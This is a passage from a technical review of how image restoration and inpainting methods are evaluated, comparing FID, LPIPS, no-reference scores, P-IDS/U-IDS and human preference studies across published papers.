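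When the originals are the reference set, FID also can't exceed the average squared distance between the features of each result and those of its original. This is because the Fréchet formula never gives more than the average squared distance under any pairing of the two sets. The limit is exact if the covariance calculation divides by N, and dividing by N − 1 makes a difference of about 0.1% for 1,000 images. With a separate reference set, a small sample can push FID above this limit, as it did in the four-image example.

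Comparing results with their own originals does not completely remove the effect of sample size. If a test set is divided into smaller groups, the average FID of the groups is at least as high as the FID of the whole set, provided the covariances are computed by dividing by N. With one image per group, the covariances are zero and the average equals the ceiling, which is the mean squared distance between the features of each result and those of its original. FID on a very small set therefore behaves partly like a full-reference measure, and gives a worse score to results whose features differ from those of their own originals.

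This matters most for inpainting. Suppose one method reproduces 1,000 originals exactly and another generates 1,000 equally realistic but different faces. With unlimited images, both could score 0. With 1,000 images and their originals as the reference set, the first method still scores 0, but the second scores higher because of the sampling error between two independent sets. Most restoration methods fall between these two, and the error probably grows with the amount of new content they add.

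The choice of reference set can thus change both the size of a score and what it rewards, but papers don't always make it clear:

| Paper | Images used for FID | Reference set |
|---|---|---|
| *FDIR* | 100 from DIV2K | The originals of the test images |
| Yismaw and colleagues | 1,000 each from FFHQ and ImageNet | Almost certainly the originals, judging by the scores |
| Luo and Huang | 1,000 each from FFHQ and ImageNet | "Real images", with no further detail |
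| Moroy and colleagues | 100 each from FFHQ and ImageNet | Not named |

In Yismaw and colleagues' test of motion deblurring without noise on ImageNet, CoDPS restored the photographs almost perfectly, with a PSNR of 43.39 dB, and had an FID of 0.622. A thousand such varied photographs would be unlikely to have so low an FID against a separate set, even if the restorations were perfect, so the FID was probably computed against the originals of the same photographs.

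Moroy and colleagues describe all their measures, including FID, as averages over individual images. Taken literally, this would make their FID a full-reference measure, the squared distance between the features of single images. The description probably applies only to PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. Their lowest FID on faces, 18.31 from only 100 images, would be easier to explain if the originals were the reference set, but the paper gives too little detail to be sure.

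Close results are hard to interpret without this information. For inpainting on faces at the lowest noise level, Luo and Huang report an FID of 17.68 for PPS and 17.97 for CoDPS. If they used separate photographs, a difference in K of about 290 would produce the gap of 0.29, and the two methods in the earlier example differed by 4,000. If they used the originals, much of the sampling error would cancel, but the score would also depend partly on how close each output is to its original. PPS is much closer as measured by PSNR, at 34.35 dB against 30.54 dB. The gap doesn't show that PPS produces more realistic faces in either case, even before considering statistical significance.

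## Restored photographs that people prefer but LPIPS ranks lower

In August 2026, Reddy, Savani and colleagues (*MagnifiQ*, 2026) showed people two restored pictures and asked which they preferred, and most votes went to the one LPIPS ranked lower.

Their method, also called MagnifiQ, enlarges a small, degraded photograph to 4,096 by 4,096 pixels in several stages. It uses a separate text description of each part of the picture to guide the new detail. FaithDiff, an earlier method, is based on the same text-to-image diffusion model but uses one description for the whole picture. On photographs from DIV8K, a collection of very high-resolution images, FaithDiff had the best LPIPS and DISTS of nine methods. Five people then compared the two methods' results on 50 photographs, without knowing which method had produced which picture:

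| | FaithDiff | MagnifiQ |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS, whole image | 0.407 | 0.504 |
| LPIPS, patches | 0.391 | 0.485 |
| DISTS, whole image | 0.212 | 0.222 |
| Votes out of 250 | 50 (20.0%) | 161 (64.4%) |

The other 39 votes (15.6%) expressed no preference. Among the votes for one method or the other, MagnifiQ received 76.3%.

Five people are too few to represent viewers in general, and their 250 votes are weaker evidence than votes from 250 different people would be. The researchers were also testing their own method. Still, a lead of more than three to one is hard to attribute to chance. The study is decent evidence that a better LPIPS score doesn't guarantee that people will prefer the result, but it can't show how often LPIPS and people's preferences differ.

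The voters may also have judged something other than similarity to the original, which is what LPIPS measures. In a larger test by the same researchers, ten people saw the degraded input beside two results, but not the original, and chose by overall quality, fine detail and consistency with the input. If the FaithDiff test used the same display, voters could not tell whether a sharp leaf or brick matched the real one.

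That larger test covered seven methods and 840 comparisons. SUPIR, another diffusion method, won 14% of its comparisons on average, while MultiDiffusion won 54%. Yet SUPIR had the better LPIPS on DIV8K, 0.598 against 0.657. The voters saw photographs from a different collection, so this is weaker evidence than the direct comparison with FaithDiff.

### A pixel that could be 0 or 1

In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) explained why such disagreements can occur even with a good full-reference measure. Distortion is the average distance between each result and its original. They define perceptual quality as how closely the distribution of a method's results matches that of real images. It is perfect if even the best possible judge, shown an image that is equally likely to be real or restored, can do no better than chance at telling which it is.

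Suppose the damage has erased a pixel that was equally likely to be 0 (black) or 1 (white), and nothing around it gives a clue. A method could fill it in three ways:

| Answer | Average squared error | Best judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 100% of the time |
| Always 0 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 0 or 1 at random | 0.5 | 50% |

Suppose a restored pixel should be either black (0) or white (1), with equal probability, and the rest of the image gives no clue which. Always answering 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25, and no other answer has a lower average. But real pixels in this example are never grey, so a judge can spot every restored one. Choosing black or white at random doubles the average squared error to 0.5, but produces the same mix of black and white as real pixels, so the judge can only guess which pixels were restored.

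A method can also settle for something in between. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the exact trade-off for squared error, a result from 2021:

lowest error = D* + (P* − P)²

D* is the lowest error any method can reach, and P* is the distance between the distribution of that method's results and the distribution of real images. P is the distance a user will accept, from 0 up to P*. The distance is the square root of the average squared gap between results and the real images they are paired with, using the pairing that makes this average smallest. The FID formula comes from the same idea. For the pixel, D* is 0.25 and P* is 0.5, so perfect realism (P = 0) raises the error to 0.25 + 0.5² = 0.5. Answering 0.25 or 0.75 at random halves the distance to 0.25 and gives an error of 0.25 + 0.25² = 0.3125.

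### What the theorem covers

Blau and Michaeli's main theorem covers every possible method for a given kind of damage. They define P(D) as the best perceptual quality, where lower values are better, that any method can reach with distortion no greater than D. They prove that P(D) never rises as D grows and that the curve is convex, so the trade-off is most severe at its two ends. When distortion is already very low, reducing it a little further requires a large loss of realism, and when results are already very realistic, making them slightly more so adds a lot of distortion.

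The proof requires a mild condition on how the distance between distributions is measured but no condition on the distortion measure, so it holds for LPIPS as well as for PSNR. By itself, though, the theorem does not establish a conflict. A looser limit on distortion admits more methods, so the best of them can hardly get worse, and the theorem would hold even if the curve were flat.

When the damage destroys information, as it does in nearly all restoration tasks, two further results make a completely flat curve unlikely. If a single method has the lowest distortion, its results may match real images in one setting, but some tiny change to the images or the damage will make them stop matching. If several methods tie for the lowest distortion, at least one of them fails to match real images.

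The steepness of the curve for a particular measure has to be found by experiment. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 super-resolution methods on six full-reference measures, plotting each measure against NIQE, a no-reference score based on the statistics of natural photographs. In all six plots, no method did very well on both scores, and among the best methods, lower distortion went with worse NIQE. One of the six measures was a distance between VGG features, which is closely related to LPIPS. Blau and Michaeli also found that the tradeoff tends to be weaker for measures that capture the content of an image, so it is probably weaker for LPIPS than for PSNR.

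The average of all the possible originals has the lowest expected squared error, so methods trained to minimize it produce blurry images. LPIPS instead squares the differences between features, so the image with the best expected LPIPS is the one whose scaled features are closest to the average scaled features of the possible originals. That image need not be blurry, but it may not look quite like any of the possible originals.

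For squared error, Blau and Michaeli also proved that perfect realism never requires more than twice the lowest possible error, a loss of about 3 dB of PSNR. A method can stay within this limit by choosing at random among the possible originals, in proportion to how likely each one is. For the erased pixel, perfect realism exactly doubles the error. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) shows that when a method has partial information about the original, it can often reach perfect realism with a smaller increase. The factor of two also applies to LPIPS, because LPIPS is a squared distance between features. MagnifiQ's LPIPS is 1.24 times FaithDiff's, so the trade-off could account for a gap of this size. But nobody knows the lowest possible LPIPS on those photographs, and the two methods may differ in how well they work.

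People's preferences also differ from perceptual quality as the theorem defines it. The MagnifiQ voters chose the picture they thought was better, rather than trying to tell real photographs from restored ones. They could prefer a picture sharper than any real photograph, even though that sharpness takes it further from the distribution of real images.

Varying the number of stages in MagnifiQ shows the trade-off more directly, because the rest of the method stays the same. Going from two stages to five worsens LPIPS on patches from 0.377 to 0.411 but improves MANIQA, a no-reference quality score, from 0.335 to 0.368. Reddy and colleagues report that later stages add sharper detail but can gradually change fine textures and features that identify a person.

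### A general image editor that wins on both

LPIPS rankings can also match people's preferences. *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (Sun, Yin and Dong, 2026) compared Nano Banana 2, a general-purpose image editor that follows written instructions, with four diffusion methods built for restoration. Twenty participants rated all five methods' results on 20 images, from 0 to 5 for overall visual quality. Nano Banana 2 had the highest average rating, the best LPIPS (0.222, ahead of TSD-SR at 0.232) and the second-best PSNR.

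Even so, Sun and colleagues distrust both results. They report that participants favoured sharp pictures with added detail and rarely marked them down for shifted colours, altered backgrounds or excess texture. In one aerial photograph, Nano Banana 2 got the colours visibly wrong but scored 4.3, while the next-best methods scored 3.5. In another picture, it added a person who was not there but still had the second-highest score of the five, 2.8. These examples are only suggestive, because participants gave one overall score and no reasons. They may have noticed the extra person but thought the well-restored text in the same picture mattered more.

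The prompt also affected how far Nano Banana 2's output departed from the input. The researchers tried 12 prompts on 35 images and counted severe departures, such as new objects or badly distorted shapes. When they asked only for an improvement, each prompt produced an average of 2 such cases, compared with 0.5 when they also asked for faithfulness to the original.

### Too little detail and too much

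In *How far have we gone in Generative Image Restoration?*, Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected four ratings for each result, because a single rating can't distinguish too little detail from too much. Detail and sharpness are rated from −3 (too little) to +3 (too much), with 0 as the ideal. Semantics (whether objects have the right form) and an overall score (how willing the rater would be to accept the picture as finished) are rated from 0 to 4.

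The study covers 354 images, 147 with artificial damage and 207 with real damage, such as old film or surveillance footage. Twenty restoration models processed every image, and 56 people rated the 7,080 results. Most detail scores fell between −2 and −1, so too little detail is still the more common fault. Only diffusion models and general image generators, not GANs or models trained for high PSNR, ever added too much detail.

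Quality also depended heavily on the subject. Most models did well on animal fur and cartoons but badly on small faces, crowds, hands and text, where people easily notice a wrong shape. The best settings for a single model also changed with the scene. One configuration of DiffBIR averaged 2.82 on hands and feet and 1.80 on aerial views, while another averaged 2.59 and 2.40, respectively. The average rating or LPIPS score over a mixed test set can therefore depend on the mix of subjects.

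### The case for human-centred evaluation

In March 2026, several of the same researchers argued more broadly that automatic scores, once a tool, have become the goal of restoration research (Yu, Hu and colleagues, *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered*). Of 26 well-known restoration models from 2014 to 2025, 25 were published with PSNR results but only five with a user study.

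They argue that LPIPS worked well when the main alternatives were blurry models trained for PSNR and sharper GANs, because it correctly ranked the GANs higher. Now, they say, it often ranks GANs above diffusion models too, although diffusion models produce more convincing buildings, faces and fur. They base this judgement of diffusion models mainly on looking at example pictures themselves. Some of them also helped to develop SUPIR and HYPIR, two generative methods that would benefit from a shift towards human preference.

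Yu and colleagues have better evidence for their view that benchmarks should report each type of scene separately. Viewers judged SUPIR at least as good as HAT, a model trained for high PSNR, in 83.5% of comparisons overall. But they judged HAT at least as good as SUPIR in 77.7% of comparisons on hand-drawn pictures and 66.6% on cartoons. Yu and colleagues also want reviewers to stop rejecting generative methods over small losses in PSNR, and they propose a public site where people vote on anonymous pairs of results.

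They acknowledge the main objections. Automatic scores take little effort to compute and are repeatable, whereas people's tastes vary with culture, context and time. In medical imaging and remote sensing, accuracy matters more than appeal. They argue that automatic scores should stay in use but should no longer be the main measure for pictures that people are meant to enjoy.

### Invented detail

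A stronger objection is that viewers who never see the original can't penalise convincing but false detail. Someone restoring a photograph of a grandparent probably wants that person's real face, even if a different one would look more attractive. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024) also gives a theoretical reason to expect this problem, which is that making restored images more realistic increases the uncertainty in them and therefore the squared error.

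Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, found that LPIPS hardly detects invented detail, even though it is a full-reference measure. They took 90 photographs, reduced each to a sixteenth of its pixels, and restored them with six generative methods. Two hundred people compared the 540 results with the originals and rated how much content was invented, lost or changed in each, from 1 (nothing) to 5 (severe). They were told to ignore differences only in sharpness or noise. Each result received about 20 ratings.

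The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.083 for LPIPS, 0.066 for DISTS and 0.162 for PSNR, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The researchers' own measure, VHA, reached 0.618. It uses a model that processes both images and text to write questions and short answers about details in each picture, such as the words on a sign or the texture of a wall. It then checks how well each picture's answers fit the other picture. This takes 101 seconds per pair, while a small network trained to predict the VHA score takes 17 milliseconds and reached a correlation of 0.659.

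The low correlation for LPIPS may overstate its weakness in comparing methods. The correlation pools 90 different photographs, and LPIPS can be higher for a picture full of leaves than for a plain wall, regardless of what the restoration method invents. LPIPS might be better at ranking the six results for a single photograph. But the low correlation means that nobody can use an LPIPS value to tell whether a given restored picture is faithful.

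The same problem appears with ordinary enlargement, which blends neighbouring pixels without a neural network and adds no new objects or textures. On one standard test set, it had a better VHA score than all six generative methods but the worst LPIPS of all, 0.456. LPIPS penalised its blur more than the invented detail in the other methods' images.

### Judging with and without the original

In *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (June 2026), Jin, Tian and colleagues directly tested whether seeing the original changes people's choices. They compared the diffusion method DPS with a modified version, RPU. At each step, RPU computes the diffusion model's proposed change from a slightly altered copy of the image, to make that change more cautious. RPU uses the same rule as DPS for correcting towards the damaged input.

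Three readers compared the two methods' results for 1,000 faces per task, once without the original and once with it. The table counts the faces on which most readers preferred one method:

| | Box inpainting | Gaussian deblurring | Motion deblurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID, DPS | 45.44 | 33.54 | 35.90 |
| FID, RPU | 50.35 | 36.61 | 39.05 |
| LPIPS, DPS | 0.400 | 0.462 | 0.440 |
| LPIPS, RPU | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.436 |
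| Without original: RPU–DPS | 68–6 | 7–6 | 2–4 |
| With original: RPU–DPS | 102–10 | 25–4 | 23–5 |

RPU has the worse FID on all three tasks, but readers who could see the original preferred RPU on all three. FID can't show whether a particular face has kept its identity. In motion deblurring, readers were almost evenly split without the original but clearly preferred RPU with it, which suggests that some of DPS's errors looked fine until readers could compare them with the original. The effect is larger in box inpainting, where the methods have to invent more of the image. There, even readers without the original favoured RPU, so its worse FID did not reflect a visible loss of realism.

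LPIPS matched the readers' preferences here by small margins, but it did not match them on ImageNet photographs. In Gaussian deblurring, RPU had a worse LPIPS than DPS (0.549 against 0.534), while readers who were shown the original preferred RPU on 8 images and DPS on 3, which is too few images to show much.

Most results were ties. In box inpainting, when readers could see the original, 888 of the 1,000 faces had no majority for either method, and in 84% of ratings readers marked both results as looking like the original. So an FID gap of about five points corresponded to a difference that readers seldom noticed or cared about. Leaving aside the statistics of such votes, the counts support the modest claim that RPU is more faithful on a small share of faces.

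### What no-reference scores add

MUSIQ, a common no-reference score, is a network trained on human ratings of ordinary photographs at several sizes. MANIQA's training relied more on artificially damaged images and the restored images in PIPAL. CLIP-IQA uses CLIP to measure whether a picture fits a description such as "good photo" better than "bad photo".

Unlike LPIPS, these scores can be used on the 207 images with real damage in Yin and colleagues' study. They also reflect improvements that older measures miss. On a benchmark of restored images, Yu and colleagues found that all three scores are higher for GANs than for PSNR-trained models, and higher still for diffusion models, while PSNR and SSIM tend to fall along the same progression.

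But they follow people's judgments only loosely. In Yin and colleagues' study, the rank correlation with overall ratings was 0.361 for MANIQA, 0.376 for MUSIQ and 0.389 for CLIP-IQA. A network that the researchers trained on their own ratings reached 0.662, although it had the advantage of learning from the same raters and models. The scores did no better at picking the winner in the Nano Banana 2 study:

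| Method | LPIPS (lower is better) | MUSIQ | MANIQA | CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.222 | 68.8 | 0.394 | 0.676 |
| TSD-SR | 0.232 | 72.1 | 0.479 | 0.708 |
| PiSA-SR | 0.237 | 71.3 | 0.468 | 0.681 |
| HYPIR | 0.240 | 67.1 | 0.407 | 0.582 |
| DiffBIR | 0.273 | 70.0 | 0.478 | 0.685 |

Participants liked Nano Banana 2 best, but it ranks last on MANIQA and fourth on the other two metrics. On 50 high-resolution photographs, MagnifiQ scores higher than FaithDiff on CLIP-IQA (0.622 against 0.577), which matches the participants' preference, but slightly lower on MANIQA (0.363 against 0.372).

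One cause of these errors is a bias towards sharpness and rich texture, which *ScaleResfusion* describes. Yu and colleagues raised the scores of images just by sharpening them. They also show photographs with natural blur, such as an out-of-focus background, whose restored versions score higher than the originals because the method wrongly sharpened the blur. A research group could exploit this bias by adding a sharpening step at the end of its method.

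No-reference scores can also rise when a model invents detail. One of the 12 prompts for Nano Banana 2 requested a clean, detailed photograph without mentioning faithfulness. Its outputs scored best on MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA but worst on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

Blau and Michaeli recommend always reporting a full-reference score together with a no-reference one. Reporting both would expose a case like that prompt, but the two scores can still miss false detail that looks good. In Ryou and colleagues' test, MUSIQ's correlation with the ratings of invented content was −0.008, and LPIPS did little better, so combining them would do little to catch such detail.

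A better-designed user study can fill part of this gap. *Perceptual Weight Space Programming for Diffusion Super-Resolution* (2026), which uses language models to adjust super-resolution models, sets out a protocol in which 30 people each make 60 comparisons. They see the low-resolution input beside two results and can choose either one or report a tie. They can separately flag a change in the scene's content, so the study can record invented details even in a result they prefer. The protocol also bases its conclusions mainly on human preference and on scores that the method did not optimise.

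## Filling large holes, where many results are acceptable

A method that fills a large hole has to invent nearly everything in it, although invented detail would be a fault in a restored portrait. In object removal, probably the most common use of inpainting, the goal isn't to stay close to the original, because the original contains the object the user wants to remove.

### Removing an object

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, who had professionals mark the flaws in inpainted images, also tested how well LPIPS judges object removal. They masked a whole object in each of 1,000 photographs, with a small margin around it, and had two methods fill the hole. Five people then picked the filling they preferred, without seeing the original. The researchers did this for four pairs of methods and kept only the cases in which at least four of the five people agreed. The table gives the percentage of these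 clear preferences that each score matched:

| Methods compared | Clear preferences | LPIPS | PSNR | MUSIQ | Artifact area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMa and ProFill | 321 | 62.3 | 56.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| LaMa and CoModGAN | 367 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 55.3 | 69.2 |
| ProFill and EdgeConnect | 560 | 12.0 | 23.9 | 49.6 | 79.8 |
| LaMa and EdgeConnect | 718 | 43.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 72.7 |
| All | 1,966 | 38.6 | 41.5 | 61.3 | 72.9 |

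LPIPS did worse than chance, which would match about 50% of the preferences. Most of the shortfall comes from comparisons between ProFill and EdgeConnect, the weakest of the four methods. In 88% of the clear comparisons between these two, LPIPS gave the better score to the less popular filling, possibly because a murky patch can have features closer to those of the missing person than a clean stretch of lawn does. Without this pair, LPIPS matched 49% of the preferences, no better than guessing. MUSIQ, which doesn't need the original image, did better. Artifact area is the group's own measure, described at the end of this section.

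### One photograph, many fillings

LPIPS can also mislead when the user would be happy to have the original content back, because the rest of the picture may not determine what was there. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Image Inpainting via Re-Inpainting Self-Consistency Evaluation*, give the example of a rock whose top is hidden. Nobody could work out its exact height or pattern from the visible part. They had Stable Diffusion fill the same hole in the same photograph 100 times, changing only the random numbers it started from. The LPIPS distances from the original varied widely, but they varied much less when the researchers hid small scattered patches instead of one connected region.

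LPIPS can give a blurry filling a better average score than a realistic one. Suppose a hole in a building's wall was equally likely to have contained a window or plain brick, and that a layer with two channels has the scaled features (1, 0) for a window and (0, 1) for brick. With weights of 1, a filling with a window has a distance of 0 if the original had a window and 2 if it had brick, so its average is 1. A smudge halfway between the two, with features (0.71, 0.71), has a distance of about 0.59 in either case, so it scores better on average although it looks like neither. This is an example of the perception-distortion trade-off.

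Suvorov, Logacheva and colleagues (2021) argue in *Resolution-robust Large Mask Inpainting with Fourier Convolutions* that LPIPS suits large holes better than pixel distances because several natural fillings may be possible. This is reasonable for small variations, such as slightly shifted bricks, but LPIPS helps much less when the filling contains a different object.

### Known pixels and the size of the hole

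Many methods copy the known pixels straight into the result, so a filling affects the LPIPS of the whole image roughly in proportion to its area. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' results on 100 photographs, LaMa's average LPIPS was 0.049 when masks covered up to 20% of the image, 0.146 for 20–40% and 0.235 for 40–60%. If the masks averaged 10%, 30% and 50%, dividing each score by the masked fraction gives 0.49, 0.49 and 0.47, so nearly all of the increase came from the larger area rather than from worse filling.

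The methods' scores also differ less when the holes are small. The best and worst of the five methods in that test were 0.016 apart on the smallest masks and 0.051 apart on the largest.

FID depends on hole size even more strongly, because it squares the differences between averaged features. If a filling shifts a feature by 1 inside a hole that covers a quarter of the picture, the average shifts by 0.25 and the mean term of FID grows by 0.0625. If the hole is twice as large, the average shifts by 0.5 and the mean term grows by 0.25, four times as much.

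Published scores can follow this rule closely. In *High-Fidelity Image Inpainting with Multimodal Guided GAN Inversion*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested LaMa on 36,500 photographs from the Places2 scene collection. LaMa's FID was 1.08 for masks covering 10–30% of the image, 7.46 for 40–60% and 21.96 for 70–90%. Squaring the area at the midpoint of each range predicts that the two larger mask sizes would have 6.25 and 16 times the FID of the smallest, and they had 6.9 and 20 times. The rule is only a rough guide, because other methods in the same test fit it less well and larger holes are also harder to fill.

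Some methods don't copy the known pixels. GAN inversion, for example, searches for an input that makes an image generator reproduce them, and the match is never exact. A researcher can paste the original pixels back in, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues show that this can leave a visible seam. Blending the two regions removed the jump in colour, but one man's glasses still had pieces missing where the regions met. Because pasting improves the known region's score but can make the picture look worse, researchers comparing methods should report whether they did it and treat every method the same way.

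### Whole image, crop or hole alone

Averaging LPIPS over only the locations inside the hole stops the known region from diluting the score, but the features at those locations still mix both regions. In the VGG version of LPIPS, each location in the last layer responds to an area up to 196 pixels wide. The box in the usual inpainting test is only 128 pixels wide, so even the location at its centre responds partly to known pixels. Painting everything outside the hole grey would remove the known content, but it would add an artificial edge and hide whether the filling suits its surroundings.

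A crop around the hole is a compromise, and the size of the crop matters. Zhang, Barnes and colleagues (2022), in *Inpainting at Modern Camera Resolution by Guided PatchMatch with Auto-Curation*, collected 1,045 photographs averaging 20 megapixels, with holes averaging 2.3 megapixels. Their method, SuperCAF, starts from a small LaMa filling and copies real texture from elsewhere in the photograph at full resolution. Most rival methods could produce only small images, so the researchers enlarged those with a super-resolution network.

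They computed FID twice, once on a square crop in which the hole takes up about a quarter of the area, and once on ten patches per photograph, each 256 pixels wide and centred inside the hole. People also chose the best of five results for each of 200 photographs:

| Method | LPIPS | FID, crop | FID, patches | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperCAF | 0.042 | 18.74 | 15.63 | 128 |
| LaMa | 0.046 | 19.20 | 35.95 | 28 |
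| MADF | 0.048 | 23.62 | 33.21 | 6 |
| ProFill | 0.048 | 24.25 | 31.26 | 10 |
| CoModGAN | 0.051 | 24.81 | 32.08 | 28 |

SuperCAF and LaMa have almost the same FID on the crop. On the patches, LaMa's FID is more than twice SuperCAF's, and LaMa falls from first to fifth among the eight existing methods in the full test. This is probably because FID shrinks a typical crop from about 3,000 pixels wide to 299, which removes most of the fine texture. The patches keep that texture, but they are too small to show whether a wall or a horizon continues correctly across the hole.

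People preferred SuperCAF to LaMa by 128 to 28, which matches the comparison on patches. The researchers were testing their own method, and enlarging the other methods' small results put those methods at a disadvantage, but the lead is very large.

*TurboFill* (Xie, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2025) scores the masked region and the whole image separately with Q-Align, a no-reference measure. In the masked region, the rival method PowerPaint V2 scores 4.78 and TurboFill scores 4.57. On the whole image, both score 4.72. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that PowerPaint's fillings clash with their surroundings. They may be right, but the gap would also shrink just because both whole images contain the same known pixels.

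### Two tables in which LPIPS and FID disagree

LPIPS and FID often rank inpainting methods differently. A well-known example comes from Suvorov and colleagues' 2021 paper, which introduced LaMa, a network designed so that even its early layers draw on the whole picture. These are its results on Places photographs for LaMa and its two strongest rivals:

| Masks | Score | LaMa | MADF | CoModGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
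| Narrow | LPIPS | 0.090 | 0.085 | 0.111 |
| Narrow | FID | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Wide | LPIPS | 0.135 | 0.139 | 0.147 |
| Wide | FID | 2.21 | 3.76 | 1.82 |
| Object-shaped | LPIPS | 0.058 | 0.061 | 0.066 |
| Object-shaped | FID | 5.35 | 6.51 | 6.40 |

On narrow masks, MADF has better LPIPS and FID than CoModGAN. On wide masks, MADF still has the better LPIPS, but its FID is twice as high as CoModGAN's. On object-shaped masks, MADF again has the better LPIPS and the worse FID, but by a much smaller margin.

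CoModGAN's design offers a plausible explanation. *Large Scale Image Completion via Co-Modulated Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zhao, Cui and colleagues, 2021) builds the model on the StyleGAN2 generator and feeds it random numbers along with the damaged picture, so that it can fill one hole in many ways. The model is trained as an ordinary GAN, with no loss term for closeness to the original. Such a method can invent a convincing tree where the original had a bench, which raises LPIPS but needn't raise FID, though a narrow gap leaves little room for this.

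The other table is from Jayaram, Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Diffusion Implicit Models*. Their method, CDIM, runs a pretrained diffusion model and repeatedly adjusts the picture to agree with the known pixels. The version called CDIM-KL allows for noise in those pixels by making the remaining errors resemble the noise. The test used a box of 128 by 128 pixels at a random position, and compared CDIM-KL with DPS, the common diffusion baseline:

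| Images | Method | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | CDIM-KL | 0.235 | 48.26 |
| ImageNet | DPS | 0.262 | 38.82 |
| FFHQ faces | CDIM-KL | 0.193 | 30.88 |
| FFHQ faces | DPS | 0.168 | 33.12 |

On ImageNet, CDIM-KL has the better LPIPS and DPS has the better FID, but on faces the reverse is true. The ImageNet scores therefore can't support a general description of CDIM-KL as more faithful and DPS as more realistic.

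Jayaram and colleagues show more clearly that LPIPS and FID reward different things. They allowed CDIM 200 passes through the network and tried different ways of dividing these between removing noise and correcting towards the known pixels. FID was always best with as many noise-removal steps as possible, whereas LPIPS and PSNR were best with a mixture. This test used faces with 92% of their pixels deleted at random, rather than faces with a box removed.

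Neither table shows which fillings look better. Suvorov and colleagues report that a crowdsourced study agreed well with their scores and favoured LaMa, but that doesn't show whether people preferred MADF or CoModGAN on wide masks. The closest evidence is from Zhang, Barnes and colleagues' study, where people chose CoModGAN as best 28 times and MADF 6 times, although MADF had the better LPIPS and, on the crop, the better FID. However, the photographs were different, and people chose among five methods instead of comparing these two directly.

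In the CDIM comparison, the researchers also added noise to the whole picture, so the scores reflect how well each method cleaned the three quarters that weren't missing as well as how well it filled the hole. Its FID scores, computed on 1,000 images, have a bias that can differ between methods. It is also unclear whether the researchers ran DPS themselves or copied its scores from an earlier paper, as they did with running times.

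Both tables are now out of date. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports that newer transformer and diffusion models surpass LaMa in perceptual quality. The paper still uses LaMa for its speed, because the task requires about 1,000 fillings per picture.

### P-IDS and U-IDS

FID has one clear advantage for large holes, which is that it doesn't penalise a filling just for being different from the original. It is also a blunt instrument when most of every picture is real. Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed two more distributional measures along with CoModGAN, called the Paired and Unpaired Inception Discriminative Scores, or P-IDS and U-IDS. They imitate a test in which a person tries to tell real images from filled ones:

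1. Take equal numbers of originals and filled images, and compute the 2,048 Inception features of each.
2. Train a linear support vector machine on them. This is a classifier that looks for a flat boundary between two groups, with as wide a margin as possible. It gives each image a number, which is positive on the "real" side of the boundary.
3. For P-IDS, count how often a filled image gets a higher number than its own original.
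4. For U-IDS, take the share of originals on the wrong side and the share of filled images on the wrong side, and average the two.

Suppose the classifier gives four originals scores of 2, 1, −0.5 and 3, and gives their filled versions −1, 1.5, −2 and 0.5. Only the second filled image scores higher than its original, so P-IDS is 25%. One of the four originals and two of the four filled images fall on the wrong side of zero, so U-IDS, the average of those two error rates, is 37.5%. Higher is better for both measures, and filled images that the classifier can't distinguish from real ones would score around 50%.

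Zhao and colleagues compared P-IDS with people's preferences at 20 data points and found a correlation of 0.870. The correlation for FID was −0.765, which is negative because a lower FID is better. The 20 points come from only two methods, CoModGAN and a retrained DeepFill v2, over a range of hole sizes. CoModGAN was far better than DeepFill v2, and larger holes are harder for both, so almost any sensible measure would correlate well with people's preferences. With so few points, the difference in strength between the two correlations could also be due to chance.

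Two other comparisons are more informative because FID was nearly tied in one and disagreed with people's preferences in the other. When Zhao and colleagues generated photographs from labelled maps, their method had an FID of 22.5 and the older SPADE had 22.6. P-IDS was 4.5% for their method and 1.1% for SPADE, and people preferred their method 59% of the time. In Zhang, Barnes and colleagues' study, P-IDS on the crop was 14.7% for CoModGAN and 10.5% for MADF, which matches people's preference for CoModGAN. LPIPS and FID did not match it.

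Zhao and colleagues also argue that P-IDS detects subtler differences. They replaced a few random pixels in each 512 × 512 photograph with copies of their neighbours. P-IDS responded to the number of altered pixels, but FID didn't respond even to 512 of them. However, 512 pixels are only 0.2% of the picture, and people might well not notice the change. A measure this sensitive could penalise a filling for traces that nobody can see.

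### When every method scores zero

The classifier behind P-IDS and U-IDS needs many images. In 2025, Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that both scores were zero for every method on the CelebA-HQ faces. They attributed this to the small number of test images and reported the scores only for the 36,500 photographs from Places2. On those photographs, LaMa's P-IDS was 10.5% with the smallest masks and 0.3% with the largest, while their own method scored 21.6% and 6.8%.

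Geometry supports their explanation. With 2,048 features, a flat boundary can almost always separate two groups of up to 2,049 images in total perfectly, however similar the groups are. A test with 1,000 originals and 1,000 filled images is within that limit. P-IDS and U-IDS score the classifier on the images it learned from, so perfect separation makes both of them zero. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this underfitting, but fitting the training images perfectly in this way is overfitting.

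A method can also score zero because its results are poor. In Zhao and colleagues' test on 10,000 faces, an older method called RFR scored 0.0% on both measures and had a very poor FID of 48.7. But when the best and worst methods all score zero, the more likely cause is that the test used too few images.

This limits the claim in the original paper, by Zhao and colleagues, that P-IDS and U-IDS converge with far fewer images than FID. In their test, which blacked out tiny squares in photographs, FID had not converged at 10,000 images. The claim seems to hold for thousands of images, but not for the thousand or fewer that restoration papers often use. Zhang, Barnes and colleagues, who had 1,045 photographs, added mirrored copies to help the scores converge. This probably helps less than the larger count suggests, because the copies are not new photographs.

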